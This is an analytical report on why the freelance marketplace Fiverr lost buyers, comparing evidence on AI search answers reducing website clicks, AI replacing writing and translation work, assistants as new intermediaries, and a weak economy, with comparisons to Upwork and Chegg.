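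For now, Fiverr still handles the buyer's payment, which is how it collects its commission. But an AI assistant's operator that knows what the customer wants and chooses what the customer sees is in a good position to ask for a share. If the operator demanded $10 of the $28 that Fiverr keeps from a $100 order, Fiverr would lose more than a third of its revenue from that order, and if Fiverr refused, the operator might send the order to Upwork. If the operator handled the payment too, Fiverr would be left with its catalogue, its reviews and its experience in settling disputes, and its freelancers are free to list elsewhere.

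Fiverr replies that its economic model has not changed. Edgeman reported that the company sees Claude and ChatGPT as a new channel at the top of the funnel, which would make them a successor to Google. This argument has some merit, because Fiverr still built a business when Google ranked it against its rivals and controlled how customers found it.

However, a customer who came from Google opened an account on Fiverr's site and could return there directly, whereas one who came from Claude may go back to Claude for the next order. Fiverr gets more than 60% of its revenue from repeat business, so the second order matters more than the first. Kaufman was also describing present terms, agreed while assistants send few customers, which are weak evidence of what an operator could ask for once Fiverr depended on it.

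Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, wants the company to be "essential infrastructure" for people and AI working together. In the autumn it opened a test version of Upwork Now, which connects an AI agent or a client with freelancers who are online and ready to start. Fiverr hopes its project-tracking system will make it similarly hard to replace. But neither company can be essential while an AI assistant can easily switch to the other.

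### Ordinary causes

Fiverr's troubles started before AI answers were common in search. It had 2.4 million active buyers at the end of 2019 and 4.2 million two years later, after the pandemic had pushed businesses online. The number was already falling in 2023, before Google introduced AI Overviews to the American public in May 2024. In September 2026 it was back at 2.4 million. From these figures alone, one might conclude that a boom had ended.

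Fiverr's own management offered an ordinary explanation in November 2025. Barchart reported that management acknowledged an uneven economy and that falling business from small and medium-sized companies was holding the marketplace back. Jason Helfstein of Oppenheimer asked whether Fiverr was turning away from such customers for good. Ofer Katz, then the finance chief, answered that the company's forecast assumed no recovery among them. Kaufman was still calling the economy "volatile for smaller buyers" in July 2026.

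Some of the weakness in July had little to do with search or AI. Levy-Dadon reported softer demand from influencer campaigns and from dropshipping, where an online shop sells goods that its supplier ships directly to the customer. She expected services revenue to be falling at a double-digit rate by the end of the year. But the AutoDS campaign did well and services revenue grew in the third quarter, so a single commercial partner could visibly affect Fiverr's results.

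Competition from Upwork is a weaker explanation. Brown also complained of disrupted search and a "challenging demand environment", which would be surprising if Upwork were taking Fiverr's customers. Both companies report higher spending per customer, with Upwork's average client spending $5,418, 8% more than a year earlier. But a weak economy or AI would hurt both companies, so their similar results don't help distinguish between those causes.

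Fiverr's July statements about AI and low-value work deserve more weight than its October statements about the funnel, because lost work is more awkward for a marketplace to admit to its shareholders than lost search traffic. AI could still be an excuse, since managers generally prefer to blame a cause outside the company rather than their own mistakes.

Fiverr does not deny that small businesses have been cautious, but it cites the sudden slowdown before the July call, when buyers with large projects kept spending. The end of a boom five years ago cannot easily explain that slowdown, or why the yearly loss of buyers more than doubled in twelve months. A worsening economy could explain both, and simple work declined in every field Fiverr sells. But simple work fell most steeply in writing and translation, which points to AI.

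### Three questions that divide the parties

The dispute is mainly about how many visits Fiverr has lost from search, how much work AI has replaced, and whether AI assistants can bring it enough customers on acceptable terms.

The first two are hard to separate. Orders that begin with a search depend on three things:

orders = searches × clicks per search × orders per visit.

Suppose 10,000 people search for a logo designer, 10% click through to Fiverr, and 3% of those visitors place an order. Fiverr gets 1,000 visits and 30 orders. If an AI answer cuts the share who click to 7%, Fiverr gets 700 visits and 21 orders. If some people instead use AI to make their logos, so that only 7,000 search for a designer, Fiverr also gets 700 visits and 21 orders. Fiverr would count the same number of visitors in both cases, although 3,000 fewer people would be looking for a designer in the second.

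Even the number of searches might not show whether Fiverr lost an order because traffic fell or because AI did the work. Brad Erickson of RBC Capital Markets asked on the July call whether Google was making more people aware of AI tools, which they then used, or whether newer models could do more. If Google's AI answer introduces a shop owner to a tool that makes the logo, Fiverr loses the click and the order for the same reason. This would look like lost traffic because the owner searched, but a better funnel would not have saved the order.

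The explanations can also be true of different customers at the same time. Taken separately, they lead to these predictions:

| Explanation | Visits lost from search | Work AI has replaced | Customers from assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiverr's funnel problem | Many, in every category; people who still arrive order about as often as before | Mostly cheap, simple jobs; large projects speed up again when traffic returns | Enough to make up for search in time, at Fiverr's usual commission |
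| Substitution | Many, but largely because fewer people want a freelancer | A lot, starting with writing and translation and moving to larger jobs as models improve | Too few on any terms, because the assistant does the job itself |
| Disintermediation | Many, with more to come as people start in an assistant instead | Possibly little; freelancers keep working but find clients through assistants | Possibly plenty, but assistants compare marketplaces and push down Fiverr's share |
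| Ordinary causes | Few beyond what weak demand would explain | Little; orders fall in most fields and recover when small businesses spend again | Few extra orders while small businesses are short of money |

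## How much traffic AI answers take from websites

Researchers have measured the loss of search visits better than anything else in this dispute, though mostly on websites other than Fiverr. Google offers AI answers in two ways. An AI Overview is a short text on the ordinary results page, usually at the top, that answers the search and cites a few sources. AI Mode is a separate, conversational version of Google Search that runs on the company's Gemini model. Google does not publish how it decides which searches get an AI Overview, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the feature.

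### How an AI answer removes a click

A website loses a visit when an AI answer leaves the reader with nothing to look up. A bakery owner who asks Google "how do I write a logo brief" can read the main advice in a summary that Google's model writes from pages such as a guide on Fiverr's site. The first ordinary link is also further down the page than it used to be.

A search for "hire a logo designer" is different because the owner still has to open a marketplace, an agency's website or a portfolio to hire one. An AI Overview might recommend Upwork over Fiverr, but a marketplace would still get the visit. AI answers should therefore take far fewer visits from pages that sell things than from pages that explain them.

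### What happens to clicks when an AI Overview appears

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 American adults let Pew track their browsing, which included 68,879 different Google searches. Pew ran the same searches again in April and got an AI Overview for 18% of them. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the overview on only 1%. When it didn't, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

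Pew also found that Google produced an AI Overview for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "what" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words.

This makes the 8% and 15% hard to compare. Someone who asks when the Eiffel Tower was built may not click on anything, with or without an AI Overview. Pew researchers tried to allow for this in a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), using a statistical model that accounted for each person's habits and the length and wording of each search. In the model's baseline case, the odds of a click were roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared, and the gap narrowed as searches got longer. The researchers still say that their data cannot show that the overviews caused the difference.

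*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment that can test whether AI answers cause changes in website traffic. The 1,065 participants, all Americans, installed a Chrome extension on their computers that randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group, of 396 people, saw Google as usual. For the second, of 374, the extension removed every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. The third, of 295, got AI Mode for every search. The main study followed each person for two weeks in January and February 2026. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change to Google or were unsure.

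When Google produced an AI Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews the extension had removed. Because the groups were random, the AI Overviews very probably caused this 38% loss. On searches where Google produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the extension had no other effect. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and the trade site PPC Land reported that the new estimate of the loss was 39.8%.

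The experiment also makes Pew's result more believable. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an AI Overview averaged 0.38 clicks, 40% fewer than the 0.63 for searches without one. In this sample, Pew's simple comparison would have given nearly the right answer.

The loss across all searches is smaller, because most searches had no AI Overview. In the revised paper, overviews appeared on 41% of searches and each reduced clicks by 0.25, an average loss of about 0.10 clicks per search. People who saw Google as usual made 0.53 clicks per search, so they would have made about 0.63 without AI Overviews. By this estimate, the feature reduced Google's clicks to other websites by about 16%.

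Websites at the top of the results lost the most. When the AI Overview was at the top of the page, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. Overviews further down had no measurable effect. But Google chooses where to put them, so the searches with overviews further down may be ones where people click more anyway.

The evidence for AI Mode is weaker. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, about a third fewer than those who saw Google as usual. But many of them removed the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed may have searched differently from the start.

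A two-week study on desktop computers also misses searches on phones and habits that take months to change. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) instead tracked real traffic to Wikipedia. It compared English articles, whose readers were exposed to AI Overviews when Google introduced them in the United States, with the same articles in other languages. It also found that the overviews reduced traffic, although anything else that affected only English readers at the time could distort the result. The paper also discusses evidence that Reddit gained, possibly because AI Overviews cite it often. A website can therefore do much better or worse than the average.

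Companies that sell search data or depend on search traffic have reported larger losses. PPC Land cites two analyses by Ahrefs, an SEO software company, which put the loss for top-ranking pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition authority that its click rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The 89% is DMG Media's worst case, and Ahrefs did not assign AI Overviews at random, so neither company's figures are a good estimate for an ordinary website. The increase in Ahrefs's estimate still suggests that losses grew between the two analyses.

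### Google's reply

Google says that websites are not losing clicks overall and that the clicks they get are better. In August 2025 Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that the total number of unpaid clicks had been "relatively stable year-over-year". Google told MediaPost that Pew's study used "a flawed methodology" and unrepresentative searches. Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* describes an April 2026 interview in which Reid said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves.

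The total number of clicks from Google to websites could be stable even if Agarwal and Sen are right. If each search brings 16% fewer clicks, Google needs 19% more searches to send out the same number, and Reid wrote that people were searching more than ever. AI Overviews do not seem to be causing the increase, since people who saw them searched no more often than people who did not. A stable total would do little for Fiverr if the extra clicks went to Reddit.

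The evidence does not support the claim that AI Overviews remove mainly worthless visits. In the revised version of their study, Agarwal and Sen compared what people did after clicking, with and without the overviews. If the claim were right, the additional visits in the group without overviews should have been shorter. But in both groups, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. Time spent on the websites did not differ measurably either. These measures don't show whether visitors bought anything, which is what matters to a marketplace.

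For a long time Google gave almost no data. In July 2026 Nick Fox, a Google executive, said that AI features were sending websites billions of clicks a week. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that nobody outside the company could check this number.

That changed somewhat on 1 December 2026, when Search Console, Google's free reporting tool, began to show website owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google repeated the claim about billions of clicks and added a new one. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that half of the websites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Google Search overall. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times Google showed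 a link to the site.

The first checks by outsiders gave mixed results. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) collected figures from ten websites, whose click-through rates in the AI features ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. The combined rate was only 0.15%, but one site accounted for 92.8% of the times Google showed a link. Without that site, the rate would be about 0.7%. Schwartz's own site, Search Engine Roundtable, had a higher rate in the AI features (0.7%) than in search as a whole (0.4%). *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) looked at publishers' websites and found that most had a lower rate in the AI features than in search as a whole.

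Even if Google's claim is correct, it does not show that websites kept their traffic. Suppose 1,000 searches used to bring a site 30 clicks. Google then adds an AI Overview to 400 of them, and the site's ordinary link on those pages gets 5 clicks instead of 12. Google cites the site in 100 of the overviews, and those citations bring 4 clicks. The site's click-through rate in AI Overviews is now 4%, above its overall rate of 2.7%, so it belongs to the half that Google describes favorably. But its total has fallen from 30 clicks to 27. Wilson-Beales likewise says that the new reports cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced.

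A site can also tell Google to leave its pages out of the AI features. One site that did so estimated that those features had been supplying 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). Opting out would not restore the old results page for Fiverr, because the AI Overview would still appear and cite other sites.

### How much of Fiverr's decline this could explain

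Fiverr's visitors come from several kinds of search, and Agarwal and Sen's revised paper gives separate figures for them. The table combines these figures, as reported by PPC Land and Search Engine Journal, with examples of searches that might lead to Fiverr. The last column assumes that every AI Overview removes 40% of clicks.

| Kind of search | Example | Share of all searches | Share with an AI Overview | Clicks lost |
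|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | "how do I write a logo brief" | 71% | 53% | 21% |
| Navigational (looking for a known site) | "fiverr login" | 18% | 15% | 6% |
| Transactional | "hire a logo designer" | 12% | 6% | 2% |

The bottom two rows may overstate the loss, because Agarwal and Sen found no measurable effect on navigational or transactional searches. But only 12% of the 68,089 searches were transactional, and 6% of those had an AI Overview. That is about 490 searches, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on transactional searches.

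These losses are small compared with Fiverr's. In the earlier example, where half of a year's buyers are new, a drop in total buyers like Fiverr's meant losing about half of the new buyers. But at the rates in the table, Fiverr would lose only 21% of its search visits, even if every visit began with a question. It would lose half only if an AI Overview appeared above every search that leads to it and the effect were closer to the 58% that Ahrefs estimated for top-ranking pages.

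Some of the loss must also have happened before the year in question, because AI Overviews were already common in 2025. Only their growth since then can explain why Fiverr did worse in 2026. Suppose the share of questions with an AI Overview rose from 30% to 53% over the year. Visits from those questions would then have fallen from 88% to 79% of their level before AI Overviews, a drop of about 10%.

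Fiverr would lose a smaller share of its orders than of its visits, because someone reading about logo briefs is less likely to buy than someone looking for a designer. For example, if 1,000 visits were split evenly between questions and hiring searches, and 1% of the question visits and 5% of the hiring visits led to orders, Fiverr would get 30 orders. If AI Overviews then took a fifth of the question visits, Fiverr would lose 10% of its visits but only one order, or about 3%.

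The experiment ended in February 2026, before the sudden summer slowdown that Kaufman blamed on Google's use of Gemini in search, so it doesn't rule out his explanation. Google may since have put AI answers on far more hiring searches than the 6% that had them in January. If half of those searches now show them, and each answer takes 40% of the clicks, Fiverr would lose a fifth of its most valuable visitors. Anyone could track this share by running a few hundred searches such as "hire a logo designer" or "product video editor price" every month and counting the AI answers. Unless the share has risen sharply, AI Overviews probably explain only a small part of the missing buyers.

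### Advertising as a replacement

If AI answers take free clicks, Fiverr can try to buy visitors with search advertisements, but the evidence conflicts on whether AI answers reduce clicks on advertisements too. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked on advertisements equally often with and without AI Overviews. But they did so on only about one search in fifty, so the experiment could not have detected a small change. PPC Land also cites a study of 42 organisations by Seer Interactive, a marketing agency. On searches with AI Overviews, the click-through rate of these organisations' advertisements fell by 68% between June 2024 and September 2025. Seer compared two dates, so other changes to Google's page or to the advertisements may explain part of the fall.

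A lower click rate leaves advertisers fewer visitors to buy, and the price of each rises if companies compete harder for them. The lower rate does not raise that price by itself, because Google's advertisers generally pay per click. Kaufman's complaint about rising acquisition costs is consistent with stronger competition, but the loss of free visitors would raise those costs too.

### Searches that never reach Google

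The bakery owner may also ask ChatGPT about logos instead of searching Google. No study of Google's results page can detect this. Agarwal and Sen's participants could all use ChatGPT freely, so any Google searches they had already replaced with it were missing from every group.

The analytics company Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, according to *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026). But this figure doesn't measure how much they use it. Someone who used to ask Google ten questions a day, and now asks it one and ChatGPT the other nine, still counts as a Google user.

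In a working paper described by UCLA Anderson Review, marketing researchers Nicolas Padilla, H. Tai Lam, Anja Lambrecht and Brett Hollenbeck studied how people's browsing changes when they start using AI assistants. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's summary, people did less traditional searching and made fewer visits to smaller websites. People choose when to start using an assistant, so another change at the same time, such as a new job, could have affected their browsing. The finding still suggests that AI assistants reduce searches as well as clicks to websites.

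If people still search Google for designers but do not click through to websites, Fiverr could win some of them back with a better position on the results page or a mention in the AI answer. If they have moved to ChatGPT, Fiverr has to reach them there, which is the purpose of its new integrations.

### Chegg

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help to students, has given much the same explanation as Fiverr. In October 2025 it announced plans to cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff. It blamed both students' use of AI and a drop in visits from Google (Lutz, 2025, *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock*).

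Chegg's loss of search traffic is almost impossible to separate from its loss of demand because the company sells answers. When a student types a chemistry problem into Google and the AI Overview solves it, Chegg loses the click and the student no longer needs its service. Putting Chegg's link back at the top would not help much, since the student could still get the solution free from ChatGPT.

Lost Google traffic explains only part of Chegg's decline, because AI was hurting the company before that traffic fell. In 2023, before Google introduced AI Overviews, Chegg warned that ChatGPT was reducing its number of new customers, and its shares fell 48%.

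Fiverr is in a better position than Chegg in one respect, because a customer who reads an AI Overview may still need the work done. A bakery owner who reads an overview about logo briefs still needs a logo, whereas an overview about a chemistry problem gives a student everything Chegg would have sold. Fiverr's position is closer to Chegg's for simple translations, because the AI answer can be the finished work.

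### What Fiverr could publish

Fiverr could settle much of the argument by reporting how many new buyers come each quarter from unpaid search, advertising, AI assistants, and direct visits to its site or app. If Google's results page is causing the decline, the number from unpaid search should have fallen much more than the others. If customers are using AI instead of hiring freelancers, the number should be falling for every source, and fastest in writing and translation. If buyers from search fell while buyers from assistants rose by a similar amount, that would mean people had changed where they look for freelancers.

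Fiverr would also need to publish conversion by source, meaning the share of visits from each source that end in an order. An overall figure would be misleading, because in the example with 1,000 visits, conversion rises from 3% to about 3.2% when the question-askers leave, although nobody has become more likely to hire. Fiverr should therefore report hiring searches separately from questions and from searches for its own name. If people who search for a designer and reach Fiverr order less often than a year ago, lost clicks cannot be the whole explanation. These searchers may be comparing freelancers with AI tools, or they may have less money.

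Search Console can help show whether Fiverr lost clicks because fewer people searched or because fewer searchers clicked. Its ordinary report shows how often Google displayed a link to Fiverr for a given search and how often someone clicked it. If "hire a logo designer" displayed Fiverr as often in September 2026 as a year before, in the same position, but brought 30% fewer clicks, people were still searching and more of them were staying on the results page. If Google also displayed the link 30% less often, fewer people were searching. Google's new AI report is less useful for this because, for privacy reasons, it groups searches by theme instead of listing each one.

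## How much freelance work AI already does

Fiverr's active buyers peaked at about 4.3 million at the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table's counts for 2024 and 2025 are from Fiverr (2026), and the latest count is from Edgeman.

| Date | Active buyers | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 4.2m | |
| End of 2022 | about 4.3m | +1% |
| End of 2023 | about 4.1m | −5% |
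| End of 2024 | 3.6m | −11% |
| End of 2025 | 3.1m | −13.6% |
| September 2026 | 2.4m | −25.8% |

In late 2024 Fiverr changed its definition of an active buyer to cover the marketplace alone, but it considered the difference immaterial.

Fiverr was already losing buyers in 2023, the year before Google launched AI Overviews, so AI Overviews cannot have started the decline. ChatGPT cannot have ended the earlier growth either. Fiverr added 1.8 million buyers in the two years to the end of 2021 but only about 100,000 in 2022, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first eleven months of that year.

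Fiverr's later buyer losses grew every year, which does not fit a pandemic boom wearing off. The company lost about 690,000 buyers in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 495,000 in all of 2025. It is impossible to tell from the total whether AI, search or the economy was responsible, but comparing different kinds of work can help, because AI does some much better than others.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed work

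Suppose a freelance site had 1,000 writing jobs a month before ChatGPT and 700 afterwards. Over the same period, video editing jobs, which the first ChatGPT could not do, fell from 1,000 to 900. If that 10% fall came from something that affected the whole site, such as a weak economy, writing jobs would presumably have fallen to 900 as well without ChatGPT. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is therefore a loss of 200 writing jobs a month, or 22% of 900.

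Economists call this method difference-in-differences. With many markets and many weeks of data, they estimate it all at once. *AI and Jobs* (2023), a study of an online freelance platform, uses an equation of this form:

log(jobs in market *j* in week *t*) = *β* × ChatGPT*ⱼₜ* + *m*ⱼ + *w*ₜ + error.

ChatGPT*ⱼₜ* equals 1 for an exposed market after the release and 0 otherwise. The term *m*ⱼ accounts for lasting differences between markets, and *w*ₜ for anything that affects all markets in the same week. The coefficient *β* is the effect of ChatGPT after accounting for both. A *β* of −0.25 means 22% fewer jobs, as in the example.

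The method assumes that both kinds of work would have moved in parallel without AI, so the estimate is wrong if writing was already declining. It also does not measure any effect that AI has on all kinds of work equally. This is partly an advantage in the dispute about Fiverr, because a loss of search traffic that affected all categories equally would not change the estimate either.

The best-known studies cover the first months after the release of ChatGPT and the image generators of 2022. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT came out, Upwork freelancers in the most exposed occupations saw their contracts fall by about 2% and their earnings by about 5%, relative to freelancers in less exposed ones. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted job posts and found a much larger effect. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises their results as a 21% fall in posts for writing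 and coding jobs that AI can automate, compared with more manual jobs, and a 17% fall in posts for image creation.

The 2% and 21% figures may be compatible, because the number of freelancers on a site can fall along with the number of jobs. If 100 freelancers share 1,000 jobs, each has ten. If the number of jobs then falls to 790 and 20 freelancers leave, the remaining 80 still have almost ten each. Yiu and colleagues, whose work is covered in the same summary, found that some freelancers left the platform as demand fell. A marketplace earns commission on all its jobs, so the 21% figure is more relevant to Fiverr.

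Teutloff and colleagues (2025) divided job posts into much finer groups of skills. Demand for work that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the expected trend, and demand for short jobs fell most. Demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%, and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled. Short, simple writing jobs were a typical Fiverr purchase, so this result fits the company's account of the business it has lost.

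Other early studies found similar effects. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that AI displaced substantial demand in the parts of the market exposed to it. *AI and Jobs* found that the number of filled jobs fell where AI mainly replaced freelancers and rose where it mainly made them more productive. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), which reviews this research, concludes that language work declined while technical work grew.

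Hui, Demirci, Teutloff and their co-authors all used data from before Google introduced AI Overviews, so Google's AI answers cannot have caused the fall in writing jobs they measured. Clients were already replacing freelancers with AI by then.

However, these estimates reflect earlier models, which could not build a working app or edit a video. Later models can do parts of both, so today's effect is probably larger and covers more kinds of work. But a client who stopped buying product descriptions in 2023 is not a new loss in 2026, so the early estimates don't show how much business Fiverr lost in the past year.

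The method can be applied roughly to Fiverr's own figures. Over twelve months, orders in writing and translation fell by more than 24%, while orders for most kinds of work under $1,000 fell by 10% or more. If all categories shared a 10% decline, writing and translation did about 16% worse than the rest (0.76 ÷ 0.90 = 0.84). AI is the most likely reason for that gap, but if writing and translation made up a fifth of all orders, the gap would add only about 3 percentage points to Fiverr's total decline. The 10% decline across nearly everything the company sells could come from lost search traffic, cautious small businesses, or AI that can now do some of the work in every field.

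### What people ask ChatGPT and what they still hire for

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers can coexist. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into the categories Upwork uses for job posts. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but 1.3% of the posts, while video and animation made up 1% and 10%, respectively.

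For each of 63 kinds of work, they then divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If people use ChatGPT instead of hiring, work with a high ratio should have lost ground on Upwork since 2023, and work with a low ratio should have gained. This was true of 43 of the 63. Another 14 lost ground despite a low ratio, and six gained despite a high one.

Chance variation in the 2023 figures would tend to hide this pattern rather than create it. If a kind of work had unusually many posts in early 2023, its ratio would be too low, and its share would probably fall afterwards as posts returned to normal. That would link low ratios with losses, the opposite of what Chin and colleagues found. The pattern is therefore reasonable evidence of substitution, but it shows only which kinds of work lost share, not how much work AI took in total.

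AI's effect is clearest in content writing. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Their share of all posts then dropped by almost a third in a year, from 1.84% to 1.27%. The share for graphic, editorial and presentation design only slipped from 10.6% to 10.5%, so even with image generators available, design posts changed at about the same rate as posts overall.

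The changes in programming are harder to interpret. Web development's share of all posts fell 2 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest drop of any category, and the share for web and mobile design fell 0.7 points. Mobile development's share rose 2.3 points, the largest gain. These changes nearly cancel out, so clients may partly have been posting similar jobs under a different category. The comparison with ChatGPT is also weak for programming, because people who build software with AI often use a coding agent instead of a chatbot.

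Kaufman says AI creates demand for longer projects, and the Upwork data partly support this. Fixed-price projects that involved AI had budgets 52% higher than other projects of the same kind posted in the same month. On hourly AI projects, clients offered only 1.5% more per hour, but the freelancers they hired worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

AI may not be the reason these projects are larger. A company that wants a chatbot connected to its ordering system may have more money than one that wants a leaflet. These projects also combine skills that clients rarely used to buy together, such as AI-generated video, editing and motion graphics, which gives Fiverr a reason to invest in matching clients with freelancers even if its search traffic recovers.

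### Which freelancers gained and which lost

Writers and translators lost the most in the early studies, and people who could build AI systems gained. But demand for beginners fell even in the fields that benefited. Clients who needed machine-learning work wanted experts, and may have used AI for the simple parts that beginners once did.

In the exposed fields, a good reputation gave freelancers little protection. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper about how AI affects freelancers' skills, cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest, with some evidence that they did worse. An excellent translator may therefore be worse off than an average video editor. The research contradicts Kaufman's view that the advantage goes to people with experience and judgment, at least for the kinds of work that AI does well. Clients may have stopped paying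 extra for good work because AI brings mediocre work close enough to it. Top-rated freelancers may also have had more business to lose.

Yiu and colleagues found that freelancers tried to adapt by bidding on fewer jobs and spreading their applications differently. Chin and colleagues describe a 2026 version of that research, in which freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and towards higher-value contracts, though skills tied to one field held some of them back. Fiverr can adapt more easily than the freelancers on it. When demand shifts from translation to AI-made video, the company can recruit video makers within weeks, while a translator may need years to learn to make videos.

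Many freelancers now use AI to do their clients' work and to learn new skills. *From Producing to Validating* argues that they can get trapped as AI lowers the market value of their skills, because they take on quick work to survive, rely on AI to finish it, and have less time to learn anything in depth. The paper does not measure how common this is. If it is common, Fiverr will have trouble finding enough people for the large, difficult projects its plan depends on.

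### Giving AI agents real freelance projects

The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI test directly what AI can do with the Remote Labor Index. They give AI agents actual freelance projects and check whether a client would accept the results.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects, including 3D models, product designs, videos, audio, floor plans, games and data analysis. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from other sources. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The median project had cost $200 and taken 11.5 hours, while the average was $633 and 28.9 hours.

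An AI agent receives a project's brief and files and works alone. Three people then compare its result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1% and GPT-5 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it had mostly succeeded at cheap ones. Evaluators rated 46% of all the agents' results as poor quality and 36% as incomplete. In one case, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client's brief called for eight minutes.

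By July 2026 the best score had risen to 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research. That is about 39 of the 240 projects, compared with six projects nine months earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes the increase to the newest models, of which Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked first at the time.

The score probably understates how much of Fiverr's business AI can replace. Most Fiverr purchases cost less than the index's $200 median, and the agents' early successes included making logos and ads, editing audio and writing reports, all common purchases on Fiverr. The standard is also stricter than many buyers need, so a free logo that fails the test could still be good enough for a café owner. Agents in the test also get no help from a person, while the café owner can ask ChatGPT for more versions.

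The score may overstate how well AI handles larger projects. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and its briefs contain everything the agent needs, whereas real clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar ones in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that a high score would not mean AI could fully automate the profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

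The reported 94.4% agreement between evaluators is also weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success, so the first scores are unlikely to be far too high. But as agents improve, more of their results will be borderline, and evaluators will probably disagree more often.

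The index rose sixfold during the same months that Fiverr's losses accelerated. This timing supports substitution as a cause of the recent decline more strongly than the 2023 studies do. The timing doesn't prove substitution, though, because an agent that can make a product video takes no work from Fiverr until shop owners use it.

### Upwork as a comparison

Upwork is also declining, though its decline started later and is smaller, which suggests that Fiverr's problems didn't come from its own mistakes. The Fiverr figure for the second quarter comes from Quartr's *Fiverr (FVRR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Upwork's figures come from StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026), except for the third-quarter figures and the forecast, which come from StockStory's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026).

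| Change from a year earlier | Fiverr, marketplace revenue | Upwork, total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2026 | −15.5% | −1.7% |
| Third quarter 2026 | −24.7% | −8% |
| Fourth quarter 2026 (forecast) | none given | −12.8% |

Upwork's revenue in the third quarter was $186 million, down from about $202 million. Upwork (2026) reported that its clients spent $914 million on freelancers, down roughly a tenth from a little over $1 billion a year before. Both marketplaces got worse in the same quarter, by nine percentage points at Fiverr and six at Upwork, which suggests a shared cause, such as new AI models, changes to Google or a weaker economy.

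Upwork has also lost clients. Average spending per client over twelve months rose 8%, so the number of clients must have fallen unless total spending grew by as much. If total spending fell 3%, for instance, Upwork had about 10% fewer clients. Fiverr lost 25.8% of its buyers in the same period.

Fast-growing work for freelancers with AI skills hides part of Upwork's decline. Excluding that work, client spending fell by roughly 15%. Some of the growth may come from web developers who do the same jobs as before but now list AI among their skills.

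Upwork's better results are consistent with either lost search traffic or AI replacing freelancers being the main cause of Fiverr's weaker ones, because a marketplace for large projects would suffer less from both. The average Upwork client spends nearly fifteen times as much a year as the average Fiverr buyer. Clients who spend that much return often and already have accounts, so changes in Google's results affect them less. Upwork also has a separate business for large companies, which are unlikely to have found it through a web search for a freelancer. But these clients also buy larger and more complicated work, which AI is worse at.

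Upwork's management also said in the summer, according to StockStory, that AI was automating simple work and that fewer clients were arriving because of changes in Google Search.

### Whether larger projects are replacing small ones

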